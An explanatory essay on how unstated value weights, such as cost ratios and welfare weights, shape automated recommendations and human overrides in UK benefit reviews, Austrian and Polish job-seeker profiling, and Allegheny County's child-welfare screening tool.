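# Human oversight of automated decisions when the value weights are unstated

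## What a value weight is and how it can go unstated

A benefits office pays far more claims than its staff can check. Some contain mistakes, so the office has to choose which ones to reopen, and software increasingly does the first sorting. The software produces an automated recommendation, which is a score, ranking, category or proposed action about a case that a person or office may act on. Agencies also use such recommendations in decisions about care, bail and donated organs, and often ask a person to check the output before acting on it.

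Such a recommendation rests partly on a prediction, for instance the chance that a claim contains an error. It also rests on a value weight, which is how much one outcome, or one person's benefit, counts relative to another in a decision. Reviewing too many claims puts people through needless inquiries, while reviewing too few means the office pays out money the law does not allow and leaves some claimants underpaid. A person or a system has to decide how bad one mistake is compared with the other, and often nobody has written that decision down.

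A reviewer, a policy-maker or an auditor might notice an unstated weight. The reviewer sees an individual recommendation before it takes effect and can override it by deciding differently. The policy-maker is the official or body that chooses the system and the goals it serves. The auditor examines many decisions together, usually from outside the office that makes them. Some laws require a reviewer in order to protect the person affected by the decision, but reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output with too little scrutiny. Whether a reviewer can do anything about an unstated weight depends on where the weight enters the decision.

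### From a cost ratio to a threshold

Suppose the software gives each claim a probability *p* that it contains an error. The office can review the claim or leave it alone, and it can go wrong either way. Call the cost of a needless review c_FP (a false positive) and the cost of a missed error c_FN (a false negative), and count the two correct choices as costing nothing. Reviewing the claim then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × c_FP, because the review is needless only if the claim was right. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of *p* × c_FN. The office does better to review when

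(1 − *p*) × c_FP < *p* × c_FN,

which rearranges to

*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold, the score above which the office treats a case differently. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. This ratio is the number of errors of one kind that the office accepts to avoid one error of the other kind.

If a missed error is four times as bad as a needless review, the threshold for review is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%. Suppose two offices use these different weights, and both predict a 30% chance of error in the same claim. With one needless review as the unit, the expected loss at 4:1 is 0.7 from reviewing the claim and 1.2 from leaving it alone, so the first office reviews it. At 1:1 the expected losses are 0.7 and 0.3, so the second office does not.

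The terms for this split come from the political scientist Herbert Simon's *Administrative Behavior* (1947), which separated value judgments, which lead towards the choice of final goals, from factual judgments, which concern how to carry those goals out. In the formula, *p* is a factual premise and the two costs are value premises. Reviewing a thousand claims that scored 30% and counting how many were wrong could show that the 30% is inaccurate, but no such count could refute a cost ratio of 4:1. A more accurate model therefore does not settle what the ratio should be.

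### The Universal Credit test

In November 2026, IBTimes UK reported in *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions was testing a machine-learning model to help select Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews. Universal Credit is Britain's main means-tested benefit for people of working age. In a Targeted Case Review, an agent asks the claimant for evidence, interviews them by telephone and corrects the payment if it is wrong. The department says its staff will continue to make every decision about a selected case.

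A month earlier, a minister had told an MP in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The two statements are compatible because a case review is not a fraud investigation. But an agent who suspects fraud during a review passes the claim to the counter-fraud team, so a model that selects claims for review can indirectly influence who is investigated.

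Until now DWP has selected claims using simple business rules, plus some random picks, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group with doubts about the new test, says that only 21% of reviews identify an error. This matches DWP's own figures in *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), which show that 243,600 of the 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025 found a claim that was wrong.

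If 21% were the threshold, it would suggest a value weight of 0.79/0.21, or about 3.8:1. The department would be acting as though one missed error were as bad as nearly four needless reviews.

This is a rough inference, because the 21% is an average over all reviews, while the threshold depends on the least suspicious claim the office still reviews. For example, three equal batches of claims with error rates of 40%, 15% and 8% average 21%, but an office that reviews all three is willing to review claims with an 8% chance of error, which corresponds to a ratio of 11.5:1. The 3.8:1 ratio would be a floor if the department worked strictly down a ranked list, but it also picks some claims at random to check for new types of error, and those reviews don't indicate the threshold. Staffing also affects the inference, since an office that runs out of agents stops before it reaches the claims that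 are no longer worth reviewing.

The yearly figures give another reason for caution. The share of reviews that found an error fell from 32% in 2022–23 to 24% and then 20%. The same calculation on each year's counts gives a ratio that rises from about 2.2 to 3.2 to 3.9. The number of agents grew from 946 to 6,061 over the same period, so the ratio more likely rose because a larger workforce reached less suspicious claims than because officials came to see missed errors as nearly twice as serious.

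All of this describes the existing reviews. The model on trial may have a different threshold, and it may predict something other than what the current rules are used to find. Dame Sarah Healey, the department's most senior civil servant, has said that the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. Whether it performs well depends on what the department wants from it, and therefore on weights that are so far unstated in the formula.

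### Where the weights sit

The published figures are good enough to calculate the formula in pounds. From 2022–23 to 2024–25 the department spent about £358 million on these reviews, or roughly £311 per review. It estimates that they saved £1,168 million, or about £4,795 for each claim found to be wrong. The department spends the £311 whether or not the claim is wrong, so the net loss from missing an error is £4,484. The table shows the threshold on that basis and after changing one assumption at a time.

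| What the office counts | Needless review | Missed error | Review if chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All estimated savings, including later years | £311 | £4,484 | 6.5% |
| Only savings that fell due by March 2025 | £311 | £2,074 | 13.0% |
| All savings, plus £500 for the claimant's trouble | £811 | £4,484 | 15.3% |

These are crude averages. The £4,795 spreads the savings over every incorrect claim, including underpaid ones, which save the department nothing. Still, the table shows how far a threshold can move without any change in the predictions.

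The table's first two rows differ in **time horizon**. When the department finds an overpayment, it estimates how long the mistake would have continued and counts the prevented payments as savings. Of the £1,168 million, £581 million fell due by March 2025 and the rest falls in later years. If an official counts only the savings up to March 2025, a case must be twice as likely to contain an error before a review pays for itself.

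The third row concerns the **cost ratio**. The department's savings measure counts overpayments recovered and prevented, but not a claimant's time or worry. Claimants have two weeks to produce the evidence, and those who miss the deadline face the suspension of their payments. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 people who had been through a review and found significant questions about whether the process can stay fair. Interviews on that scale can show what a review is like but cannot put a price on it. The £500 in the table is invented. A price of just under £900 would raise the break-even point to 21%.

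Officials sometimes announce a ratio that looks like a value weight. Sir Peter Schofield, then the department's permanent secretary, told Parliament that the reviews had delivered a 1:7 return, but later corrected this to say they were "initially expected to deliver" one. The ratio compares money saved with money spent. It is again an average, and it gives the claimant's burden a weight of zero without anyone having to argue that zero is right.

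Weights also enter through the **target variable**, the measured quantity that a model is built to predict. In 2024–25 the targeted reviews found errors in 20% of claims, fewer than the 24% found in a random sample that the department drew for its annual statistics. The department told the National Audit Office that the random sample records any error of 10p or more, whereas the reviews look for larger ones. That explanation is reasonable, and it shows that "error" needs a definition before anyone can predict it. If one claim has a 40% chance of being £5 out and another has a 15% chance of being £400 out, a model that predicts any error ranks the first claim higher, while a model that predicts money lost ranks the second higher, because its expected loss is £60 against £2. A model that predicts only overpayments would miss the people whom the department pays too little.

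The threshold can be set without regard to the cost ratio. In 2024–25 an agent completed about one review a day. If the new model ranks claims and agents start at the top, the effective threshold is the score of the last claim they have time to review that day. Whoever sets the staffing budget therefore sets the threshold, perhaps without ever having seen a score.

Value weights can also determine which **groups** get priority. A welfare weight is the value weight that a policy places on a benefit to one kind of person relative to the same benefit to another, and costs can be weighted in the same way. The department already runs one machine-learning model, which flags risky requests for advances, early payments to claimants who cannot wait for their first regular one. Its own assessment for 2024–25 found that the model referred people aged 45 and over, and people who were not UK nationals,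 more often than the results of those referrals justified. The department concluded that it was still reasonable and proportionate to use the model, which it found to be about three times as good at spotting fraud risk as random selection. That conclusion depends on a judgment about how much extra inconvenience for older and foreign claimants a given gain in detection is worth. The department's published reasoning expresses this judgment only in words such as "reasonable" and "proportionate", without giving a number.

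The **wording of instructions** can also leave a value weight unstated. The National Audit Office urges the department to bring overpayments down to a level that represents "a cost-effective control environment". Officials will read this differently depending on whether they count only public money or also count claimants' lost fortnights. Alfred de Grazia, a political scientist at New York University, recorded a comic example of the problem in 1952. An American army camp had banned smoking in bed, and the order seemed clear until soldiers wanted to get round it. They found loopholes, and the commander had to issue a definition. A man with both feet on the floor was using the bed as a chair and could smoke, but a man with one foot up whose cigarette set the bed alight had been smoking in bed.

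### Three senses of "tacit"

A tacit value shapes decisions although nobody states it. The word covers three situations, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes nobody *can* state the value. Charles Lindblom gave the classic explanation in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959). He thought that real administrators choose their objectives and the means to them together, rather than clarifying the objectives first, as the textbook view has it. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a page of teaching notes on the article, describes setting goals and analysing policies as "closely intertwined". An administrator compares a few concrete policies that differ slightly, and finds out what she values by preferring one of them. For example, the manager of a benefits office may be unable to say how many needless reviews she would accept to catch one more error, yet she may choose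 at once between a list that catches 1,000 more errors and one that spares 3,000 people a needless review. If she takes the first list, a missed error is worth at least three needless reviews to her, and a few more such choices would narrow the figure down.

Sometimes a value weight goes unstated because nobody wants to state it. The department says that some of the new model's criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system, and this is a fair concern because a fraudster who knows what triggers a review can avoid it. But the argument applies much more to the criteria than to the weights. Publishing a ratio of 4:1 would do little to help anyone invent a claim. It would oblige a minister to defend the number, however, and that may be a bigger source of reluctance than fraud. A department can become more willing to publish: this one kept its early-2024 fairness analysis of the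 advances model to itself, but released the detailed results of a later one in July 2025, after repeated pressure from a parliamentary committee.

Sometimes nobody decided the weight. The rise in the implied ratio from 2.2 to 3.9 may well have been a by-product of recruitment. To take a more ordinary example, many statistical packages sort cases at 50% unless the user changes the setting, so an analyst who leaves it alone adopts a ratio of 1:1 for the whole agency. Questioning the staff or demanding disclosure won't help here, because there is no view to uncover. Someone with the authority to set the weight has to decide it for the first time.

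De Grazia, whose army camp example comes from *The Science and Values of Administration II* (1961), grouped these together as values that are "unconscious or silent". He thought some administrators, like musicians who play by ear, can be very good at their work while giving only vague accounts of how they do it. Advice that rests on silent values is logically defective, in his view, but may be almost as useful as advice that states them. He was stricter about neutrality. Practical advice takes the form "To get A, do X", so somebody has to supply A. He held that such advice can be neutral only if people make the goals explicit and agree to give them fixed weights for as long as the advice stands.

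Lindblom's administrators could not meet that condition, at least not in advance. His argument is a good reason not to ask officials to produce a number out of their heads, but it is a weaker defence of leaving the number unstated once software does the sorting. Human staff can treat each case a little differently and never settle on a ratio, while a program that flags claims at a cut-off behaves as though it had one from the first day. Officials can still reach the weight by Lindblom's route, through choices between concrete lists, and then write down what those choices imply. De Grazia counted the inference of values from administrative behaviour among the legitimate sources, alongside surveys and the stated aims of an organisation's sponsors, though he added that science alone cannot choose among these sources. Auditors now have statistical methods for making that inference.

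In Lindblom's account, the test of a good policy is that people agree on it, even if they disagree about its purpose. Two officials might both accept a 20% threshold, one because she wants to recover overpayments and the other because he wants to find people who are underpaid. Their agreement would end if the department offered them a model that predicts only overpayments, because it would not serve his purpose.

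### What a disagreement can mean

Suppose software gives a claim a 30% chance of error, which is above the 20% threshold, so it recommends a review. The person checking this recommendation thinks the office should leave the claim alone. She could be right, or at least reasonable, in three different ways.

She may have found a mistaken prediction. Perhaps the model overstates the risk for older claimants, and the true rate among claims like this one is 10%. Or she may know a fact that the system lacks. The score could be sound for claims with the same recorded details, but she has spoken to the claimant and knows that the odd payment in March was a redundancy cheque, which he reported at the time. (Such gaps are to be expected, because the department's own systems do not let staff see everything it holds about a claimant.) Or she may accept the 30% and have no special knowledge, but hold different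 values. She considers a needless review as bad as a missed error, so her threshold is 50%, and 30% is well below it.

Each reason for an override calls for a different response. The people who built the model should correct a mistaken prediction. A missing fact justifies an exception in this case, and perhaps a new field on the form. A difference in values should go to the policy-maker, because a reviewer who applies 1:1 without telling anyone in an office that uses 4:1 has changed the policy for the claimants whose cases she reviews. She may also be the only person in the office who has noticed that the policy is bad. The office sees the same override in all three cases, and it can't work out the reason from the recommendation she overrode, which is only a name on a list.

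A reviewer's agreement is no easier to interpret than her disagreement. Suppose she thinks the true chance of error is 60% and would leave alone any claim under 50%. She will send the 30% claim for review without comment, even though she disagrees with both the prediction and the weight.

The department's existing model for advances shows how a sensible safeguard can make this harder. Claims that score above a threshold go to a caseworker, mixed with a control group. To guard against automation bias, which it does well, the department removes the score and doesn't tell her whether the model selected the claim. She decides whether the request is genuine, and the department adds her finding to the data it uses to improve the model. Over time these findings can correct the model's predictions, but they don't show whether the threshold was in the right place, because nobody asked her whether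 the claim had been worth stopping.

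## Employment offices: caseworkers who do not know the ministry's priorities

A caseworker in an employment office usually has more clients than places on training courses. She may know more about a client's history than any database contains, but to judge whether he should get a place, she also needs to know who the places are meant for. The ministry might want as many people as possible in work by next year, or it might want to help those who would otherwise stay unemployed longest, and these aims favour different clients. Austria and Poland both built software that sorted job-seekers into three groups, each given different help, and both let the caseworker make the final decision about a client's group.

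### Austria's middle group

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), announced its system in October 2018. A private company had built the statistical model behind it, which estimated each person's job prospects from their employment history and details such as age, gender, citizenship and health. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) describes the three groups of job seekers and the help planned for each.

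| Group | Who belongs to it | Planned help |
|---|---|---|
| A | More than a 66% chance of at least three months' work in the next seven months | Less |
| B | Everyone else | Most |
| C | Less than a 25% chance of at least six months' work in the next two years | Less, with supervision by an outside body |

The AMS justified this by saying that, in its experience, expensive programmes did little to improve the job prospects of people in A or C. The Flemish employment service instead contacts the people with the highest risk scores first, according to *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023). German caseworkers, who mostly estimate prospects without statistical software, also give special support to people likely to stay unemployed for a long time, according to *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2021).

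The AMS's argument needs a value premise as well as a factual one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a course raises the chance of a job by 10 percentage points for someone in B and by 4 points for someone in C. B should come first if a job counts the same whoever gets it. But if the ministry gives a job for someone in C more than 2.5 times the welfare weight of a job for someone in B, C should come first. Advisers could correct a client's group, but people above them set the rule that group C gets less.

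The model's treatment of women caused the most heated public argument. An illustrative version in the documentation subtracted 0.14 from women's scores and counted care obligations only against women. The president of the AMS replied that such obligations had little effect on men's job prospects, and the AMS said the system captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. This may be a good defence of the prediction, but the effect of a lower score on a woman depends on which group boundary she is near. It can move her from group A to group B, where she gets more help, or from B to C, where she gets less.

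The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020 because it saw no sufficient legal basis for processing the data. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS that December, but the Higher Administrative Court ordered a new review. On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The judges reasoned that using the system was not prohibited automated decision-making, because advisers kept full authority to decide and could override it. They also found that advisers had received training and always interviewed the client first, according to the trade news site PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

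The AMS won too late to save the project. It had already had to delete the system's data, and the project is definitively dead, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. Eurofound describes the ruling as supporting the tool's "continued use", but the AMS had only piloted the system and never ran it live, as *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) notes. Nobody can therefore count how often advisers would have used the power on which the court relied. Such counts are rare, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of another public employment system, still finds limited evidence on how public-sector systems work inside the offices that use them. Poland is one of the few countries with some evidence of this kind.

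### Poland's fixed shares

Poland introduced profiling in 2014. The software scored each answer in a 24-item questionnaire from 0 to 8, with higher scores meaning that a person was harder to employ. It grouped the answers under two headings, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to enter it, added up the scores, multiplied the totals by coefficients and compared the results with fixed cut-offs. Profile I was for people who needed little help, profile II gave access to the widest range of programmes, and profile III offered almost nothing in practice.

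By law, the profile had to be appropriate to the person's needs. But Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, found from the ministry's internal papers that officials had adjusted the formula until it put roughly 20% of people in the pilot data in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. The officials did no statistical analysis of what people needed or of their chances of finding work. In 2015 they changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15% without telling parliament or the public, though they estimated that the change would affect the classification of hundreds of thousands of people.

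The questionnaire contained other value judgments. One question asked what a person could do to improve their chances, and the ministry's handbook treated every answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" as a sign of the right attitude. Those answers included working without a contract, although Polish labour law requires a written one. People who had registered to get health insurance, as the law entitled them to, counted as less employable. The handbook gave caseworkers some idea of the ministry's outlook, but the software hid the scoring formula.

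Caseworkers rarely changed the result. In early statistics, they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) puts the share below 4%. Niklas writes that most caseworkers lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. Agreeing was also easier because caseworkers had to give reasons only when they departed from the recommendation.

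Good recommendations are an unlikely explanation for the low override rates here, because in the government's own evaluation 80% of local offices wanted the system changed and 44% called it useless in their daily work. The Austrian court treated the power to override as evidence of real human involvement, but Polish caseworkers had that power too, and in many offices the computer in effect made the decision.

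The override rate doesn't capture everything caseworkers did. Some treated the score as one part of a broader interview, and others adjusted the profile to what the client hoped for. Caseworkers could also get the profile they wanted by choosing different answers in the questionnaire, which would not count as an override. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* gives the actual shares as 2% in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. Profile I was at least 13 percentage points smaller than the ministry had planned, and overrides in fewer than 4% of cases cannot explain that gap. Caseworkers' choice of answers might explain part of it, as might clients who had learned to game the questions or a pilot that was unrepresentative of the country.

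The government abolished profiling in 2019 for reasons that had little to do with the system's priorities. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, had gone to court to obtain the scoring rules, and the state audit office had found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In *Wniosek Rzecznika Praw Obywatelskich*, Human Rights Commissioner Bodnar (2016) asked the constitutional court, the Trybunał Konstytucyjny, to strike down the provisions, partly because the unemployed had no adequate way to appeal against a profile. In 2018 the court ruled unanimously that the scheme was unconstitutional because parliament, not a minister, should have specified which personal data the tool could use. If parliament had listed the data in the statute, that objection would not have applied and the hidden shares could have stayed.

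### A model with two decision-makers

*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024), by Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues at the University of Vienna, uses employment services as its motivating example. In the paper's model, a policy-maker chooses an algorithm, which makes a prediction about each person and recommends a treatment, such as a course. A reviewer, who may have facts the algorithm lacks, sees the recommendation and decides what the person gets.

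The policy-maker picks the algorithm that gives the highest value of

F(A) = g(A) + Σ w_m ρ_m(A).

Here A is one of the available algorithms, and F(A) is how good the policy-maker considers it overall. The term g(A) is the main objective, such as how many people find work. Each ρ_m(A) is a statistic about society that the policy-maker also cares about, such as the gap between men's and women's unemployment, and m numbers these statistics from 1 upward. Each w_m is the value weight on statistic m, and Σ means that the weighted statistics are added together.

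For example, suppose one algorithm would get 1,000 people into work and leave a gender gap of 4 points, while another would get 950 into work and leave a gap of 2 points. If the policy-maker would give up 20 jobs to close the gap by a point, w is −20 and the algorithms score 920 and 910, so she chooses the first. If she would give up 30 jobs, they score 880 and 890, so she chooses the second. Her choice depends on w, which is not in the information the caseworker sees about a client.

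Tschiatschek and colleagues draw two observations from this. The first is that if nothing limits the reviewer, the policy-maker has no control over which goals the system achieves. This is almost true by definition, because a reviewer who can change every recommendation can follow any policy she likes.

They also observe that a policy-maker who ignores the reviewer can choose the wrong algorithm, even if the reviewer may change only a small share, ε, of the recommendations. They prove this by constructing a case, which is easier to follow with numbers. Say one algorithm is right 82% of the time and a second is right 80% of the time, and the reviewer may change 5% of the recommendations. The first algorithm's mistakes come from events that nobody in the office could foresee, such as a factory closing. The second's come from facts that clients mention in interviews, such as a job offer. The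 reviewer can't improve on the first algorithm's 82%, but she can raise the second's 80% to 85%. A policy-maker who compares the algorithms without the reviewer picks the first, which is less accurate in use.

The proof sets every value weight to zero and assumes a reviewer who only corrects mistakes. It therefore shows that a policy-maker sometimes needs to know what reviewers can add, even without a clash of values. It does not show how common such cases are.

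As a safeguard, the paper suggests the policy-maker could choose the algorithm with the best result under the worst possible reviewer, but this can be too cautious. If a hostile reviewer could spoil 5% of decisions under either algorithm in the example, the worst cases would be 77% and 75%. The policy-maker would pick the first algorithm again and miss the 85%.

### The housing experiment

Tschiatschek and colleagues ran simulations, without human reviewers, to see how much a reviewer's choices could matter. They used the Boston housing data, a standard set of 506 records with 13 features each, partly because most public employment datasets contain no information about individuals. Their models predicted whether local house prices were above or below the median. Two features, the share of Black residents and the property tax rate, stood for characteristics that should not affect decisions,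 and the models were penalized when their decisions depended on either. The policy-maker's weights on the two penalties were 0.5 and 0.25.

In one test, they found that a wide range of other weights would have changed at most 1% of the decisions, or about five records. They conclude that a reviewer who can change even that few decisions takes over some of the policy-maker's power, because her changes determine which of those weights the final decisions fit. Another, less alarming reading is that the exact weight hardly mattered in this dataset, since a dispute over it would have changed about five outcomes.

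Another test simulated a well-meaning expert who changed randomly chosen recommendations to match the answers the data recorded as correct. The fairness statistics got worse as the number of changes grew, because the recorded answers were themselves biased. If the ministry meant to change past hiring patterns, an employment adviser could cause the same problem by accurately moving clients into the groups those patterns would predict.

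In the last test, the researchers examined what happens when reviewers work locally. They split the records in two by the measure of Black residents, trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest. In the table, a higher penalty means the decisions depended more on the protected feature.

| Who decides, and how | Penalty for share of Black residents | Penalty for tax rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
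| One policy for everyone | 6.65 ± 0.58 | 3.40 ± 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Local reviewers correct decisions to match the data | 7.99 ± 0.56 | 3.56 ± 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Local reviewers pursue the policy-maker's goals in their own area | 5.94 ± 0.53 | 3.88 ± 0.29 | 0.48 |

The paper presents the single policy as the best trade-off and infers that reviewers need to coordinate. The numbers support this only weakly. With the weights from the earlier tests, the combined penalty is about 4.2 for the single policy and 3.9 for local reviewers who pursue the same goals, and the local reviewers are slightly more accurate. These differences are not much larger than the standard errors (the figures after ±). An accuracy of 45% is also poor, because randomly guessing which half of a list a record belongs to would be right about 50% of the time.

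The general argument for coordination is sounder than the experiment. A goal such as equal access for men and women across a country depends on the combined decisions of all caseworkers, and a caseworker with 80 clients in one town can't tell from her own files whether the country is meeting it.

### Overriding without the weights

A caseworker who accepts every recommendation isn't checking anything. But one who overrides recommendations freely may, perhaps unknowingly, defeat a policy that a minister was entitled to adopt.

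In the invented Austrian example, caseworkers in one district feel sorry for 50 clients in group C and move them to group B, where they take course places that 50 other clients would have had. The district loses five expected jobs among the clients who missed out and gains two among those who were moved. If the ministry counts all jobs equally, the overrides result in a net loss of three jobs. If it counts a job for someone in C three times as much, the two jobs count as six and the overrides improve on the rule. The caseworkers' decisions and reasons are the same in both cases, so they can't know whether they have improved on the rule unless somebody tells them the weight. The ministry's records would not help much either, since an override does not show whether the caseworkers doubted the prediction or held different values.

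Tschiatschek and colleagues think the policy-maker should tell reviewers which values the system is meant to serve. They suggest showing reviewers examples of cases where the policy-maker would want an override, and up-to-date statistics on everyone's decisions. The policy-maker could also infer a reviewer's values from her past decisions and compare them with the intended ones.

The Polish ministry had a written target of 60% of people in profile II. It could have told caseworkers this target, but a caseworker can't use a percentage to decide an individual case. If running statistics showed her that her office had reached 65%, she might move someone out of profile II to correct the total, regardless of his needs. The law required her to consider those needs, so telling her the target would have exposed a conflict between the ministry and parliament that she had no authority to settle. The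 remedy of telling caseworkers the policy-maker's goals assumes that those goals are legitimate.

A memo about the ministry's values would not have given the caseworker more time or made her less afraid of her supervisor. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 study of Polish caseworkers, identifies four kinds of influence on their ability to oversee the system: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Such a memo addresses only some of these.

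The remedy is harder to apply when the policy-maker can't state the weights. The AMS could explain that it wanted cost-effective help and publish its cut-offs of 66% and 25%, but an adviser still wouldn't know how many jobs in group B it would give up for one in group C. Its managers may never have considered the question. Tschiatschek and colleagues accept that values are difficult to articulate. They propose interviewing policy-makers about their aims, drafting an objective, finding an algorithm that serves it and revising the draft until the policy-makers recognise it as theirs. This resembles Lindblom's idea that administrators discover their values by choosing between concrete policies. The AMS's managers could start by choosing between ten jobs in B and four in C, then raise the number in C to six and then eight, and see where their choice changed.

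This could work for a small group of managers with time to spare and similar politics. If a minister switches at six jobs in the interviews and the head of the employment service at nine, somebody still has to decide between them before there is a weight to pass on. The paper also suggests that when nobody can quantify a value, researchers study the cases where reviewers often change the recommendation and ask them why. In Poland that would have meant studying fewer than 4% of decisions, mostly by caseworkers who had the time and the nerve to object.

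Stating even a rough weight would make some overrides easier to interpret. An adviser who knows that the AMS counts every job equally can report that a particular client in C would gain far more from a course than the AMS assumes, and the AMS can later check whether such clients do find work. If she instead thinks jobs for clients in C should count for more, she can tell the people who chose the rule, without having to overstate her client's prospects.

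## Child-welfare screening: workers who override a risk score

Polish caseworkers changed fewer than 4% of the profiles that their software produced. Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have been much more willing to disagree with theirs. In the first 17 months after the county introduced a risk score, they declined to investigate about a third of the reports that the software had marked for investigation by default. It is harder to tell whether they were correcting factual errors in the score or applying their own value weights.

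### From the call to the decision

Allegheny County's Department of Human Services introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built it, according to the department's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

A decision begins when someone calls the hotline about a child. State law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse or severe neglect, so the tool has no role in those cases. In other cases, a call screener writes down what the caller knows, looks up the family's records and assesses the danger. She recommends screening the report in, which means a social worker will visit and investigate, or screening it out. She then runs the tool and passes the report and its score to a supervisor, who makes the final decision (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022, *How Child Welfare Workers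 Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*).

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the score comes from a county database linking 21 sources, including child-protection files, publicly funded mental health and drug treatment, and jail bookings. The first version of the tool, which ran until November 2018, had two models. One estimated the chance that the child would be reported again within two years if the county screened the report out, and the other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county screened it in. The tool converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score across both models and all the children in the report.

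If any child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the report became a "mandatory screen-in", but the screener could still screen it out with a supervisor's approval. The rule applied to 29.3% of the children in reports where staff had discretion.

Later versions predict only foster care. The county has also changed its rules for using the scores several times. The table shows the most recent rules described in *The Devil is in the Details*, the American Civil Liberties Union's web version of a 2023 audit by Gerchick and colleagues.

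| Protocol | Which reports | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | At least one score of 18 or more, and at least one child under 16 | Investigate, unless a supervisor overrides |
| Low-risk | All scores 12 or lower, and all children aged 7 or over | Screen out (a recommendation only) |
| None | All other reports | Use their own judgment |

### Value choices inside the score

The model predicts only whether the county will remove a child from home, although the department describes the score as the likelihood of the child "experiencing harm" within two years. Removal often follows harm, but it is the agency's own decision. A child can suffer badly without entering foster care if nobody notices. Health-care software that predicts spending instead of illness has a similar problem. The tool also influences which families the county investigates, and therefore which children it removes,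 so its predictions can help cause the removals that later count as evidence of their accuracy.

Converting to ranks removes information that a screener would need to weigh the two possible mistakes. Each score covers 5% of the children in the developers' test data from 2010 to 2014. A score of 20 means that a child's estimated chance of removal is in the top 5%, but the county removes fewer than half of the children who get that score. A screener who thinks an investigation is worthwhile above a 20% chance of removal can't tell from a score of 16 whether a child's chance is that high.

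The tool assigns a household the highest score among its children. Gerchick and colleagues imagine a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The caller is worried about the five-year-old, but the 15-year-old's score places the whole household under the high-risk protocol.

Larger families are more likely to reach the cut-off because they have more children who could reach it. The scale is built so that 15% of the children in the test data scored 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, a family with four children would have a 48% chance (1 − 0.85⁴) of including at least one such child. Siblings resemble each other, so the true figure is lower, but it still rises with family size. The audit found that 33% of Black households would count as high risk, against 20% of other households. Family size does not explain this gap, because Black households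 also scored higher than other households of the same size.

Using the highest score is defensible. A social worker visits a home, and danger to one child is enough reason to go. County staff also had to assess every child in a report long before the tool existed. But the developers could have shown each child's score separately. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a field experiment with another tool by the same developers. That tool lists each child's score and displays the household's highest most prominently.

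The screening rules treat some errors as worse than others without stating how much worse. A baby with a score of 1 never triggers a recommendation to screen out, while an eight-year-old with a score of 12 can. Someone evidently decided that missing harm to a young child is worse than missing harm to an older one. The rules also make it harder to leave a high-scoring family alone than to investigate a low-scoring one, which suggests that the county considers a missed danger worse than a needless investigation.

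Choosing which records to use also involves values. In a 2017 report, the developers called one of their thresholds for choosing variables "rather arbitrary". Gerchick and colleagues retrained the model without data from the juvenile probation system. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen child who was later removed from home above one who wasn't, fell from 0.739 to 0.737. Among families with a probation record, the share who counted as high risk would have fallen by more than 10%. The auditors conclude that including such records is a policy choice, because it barely affects accuracy. This is generally right, but AUC averages over the whole ranking, so a model could get worse around the score of 18, where the decision changes, without much change in its AUC.

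A screener sees one number and can't see most of these choices. She can disagree with the number without knowing whether she objects to a record, a sibling's score or a cut-off.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

A fault in the county's software created an unplanned test of which errors screeners can correct. For some families, database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed a miscalculated score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff saw and did. Their data covered 11,802 Allegheny reports from before and after the tool's launch. Most errors were small, but some moved a family across the mandatory screen-in threshold.

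| What the screen showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Any mandatory screen-in | 66% |
| A mandatory screen-in that should not have been one | 57% |
| A score of 11–15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Any other score of 11–15 | About 30% |

Staff were therefore less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, and they were especially good at identifying families whose risk the tool had understated. When social workers investigated families with a displayed score of 11–15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

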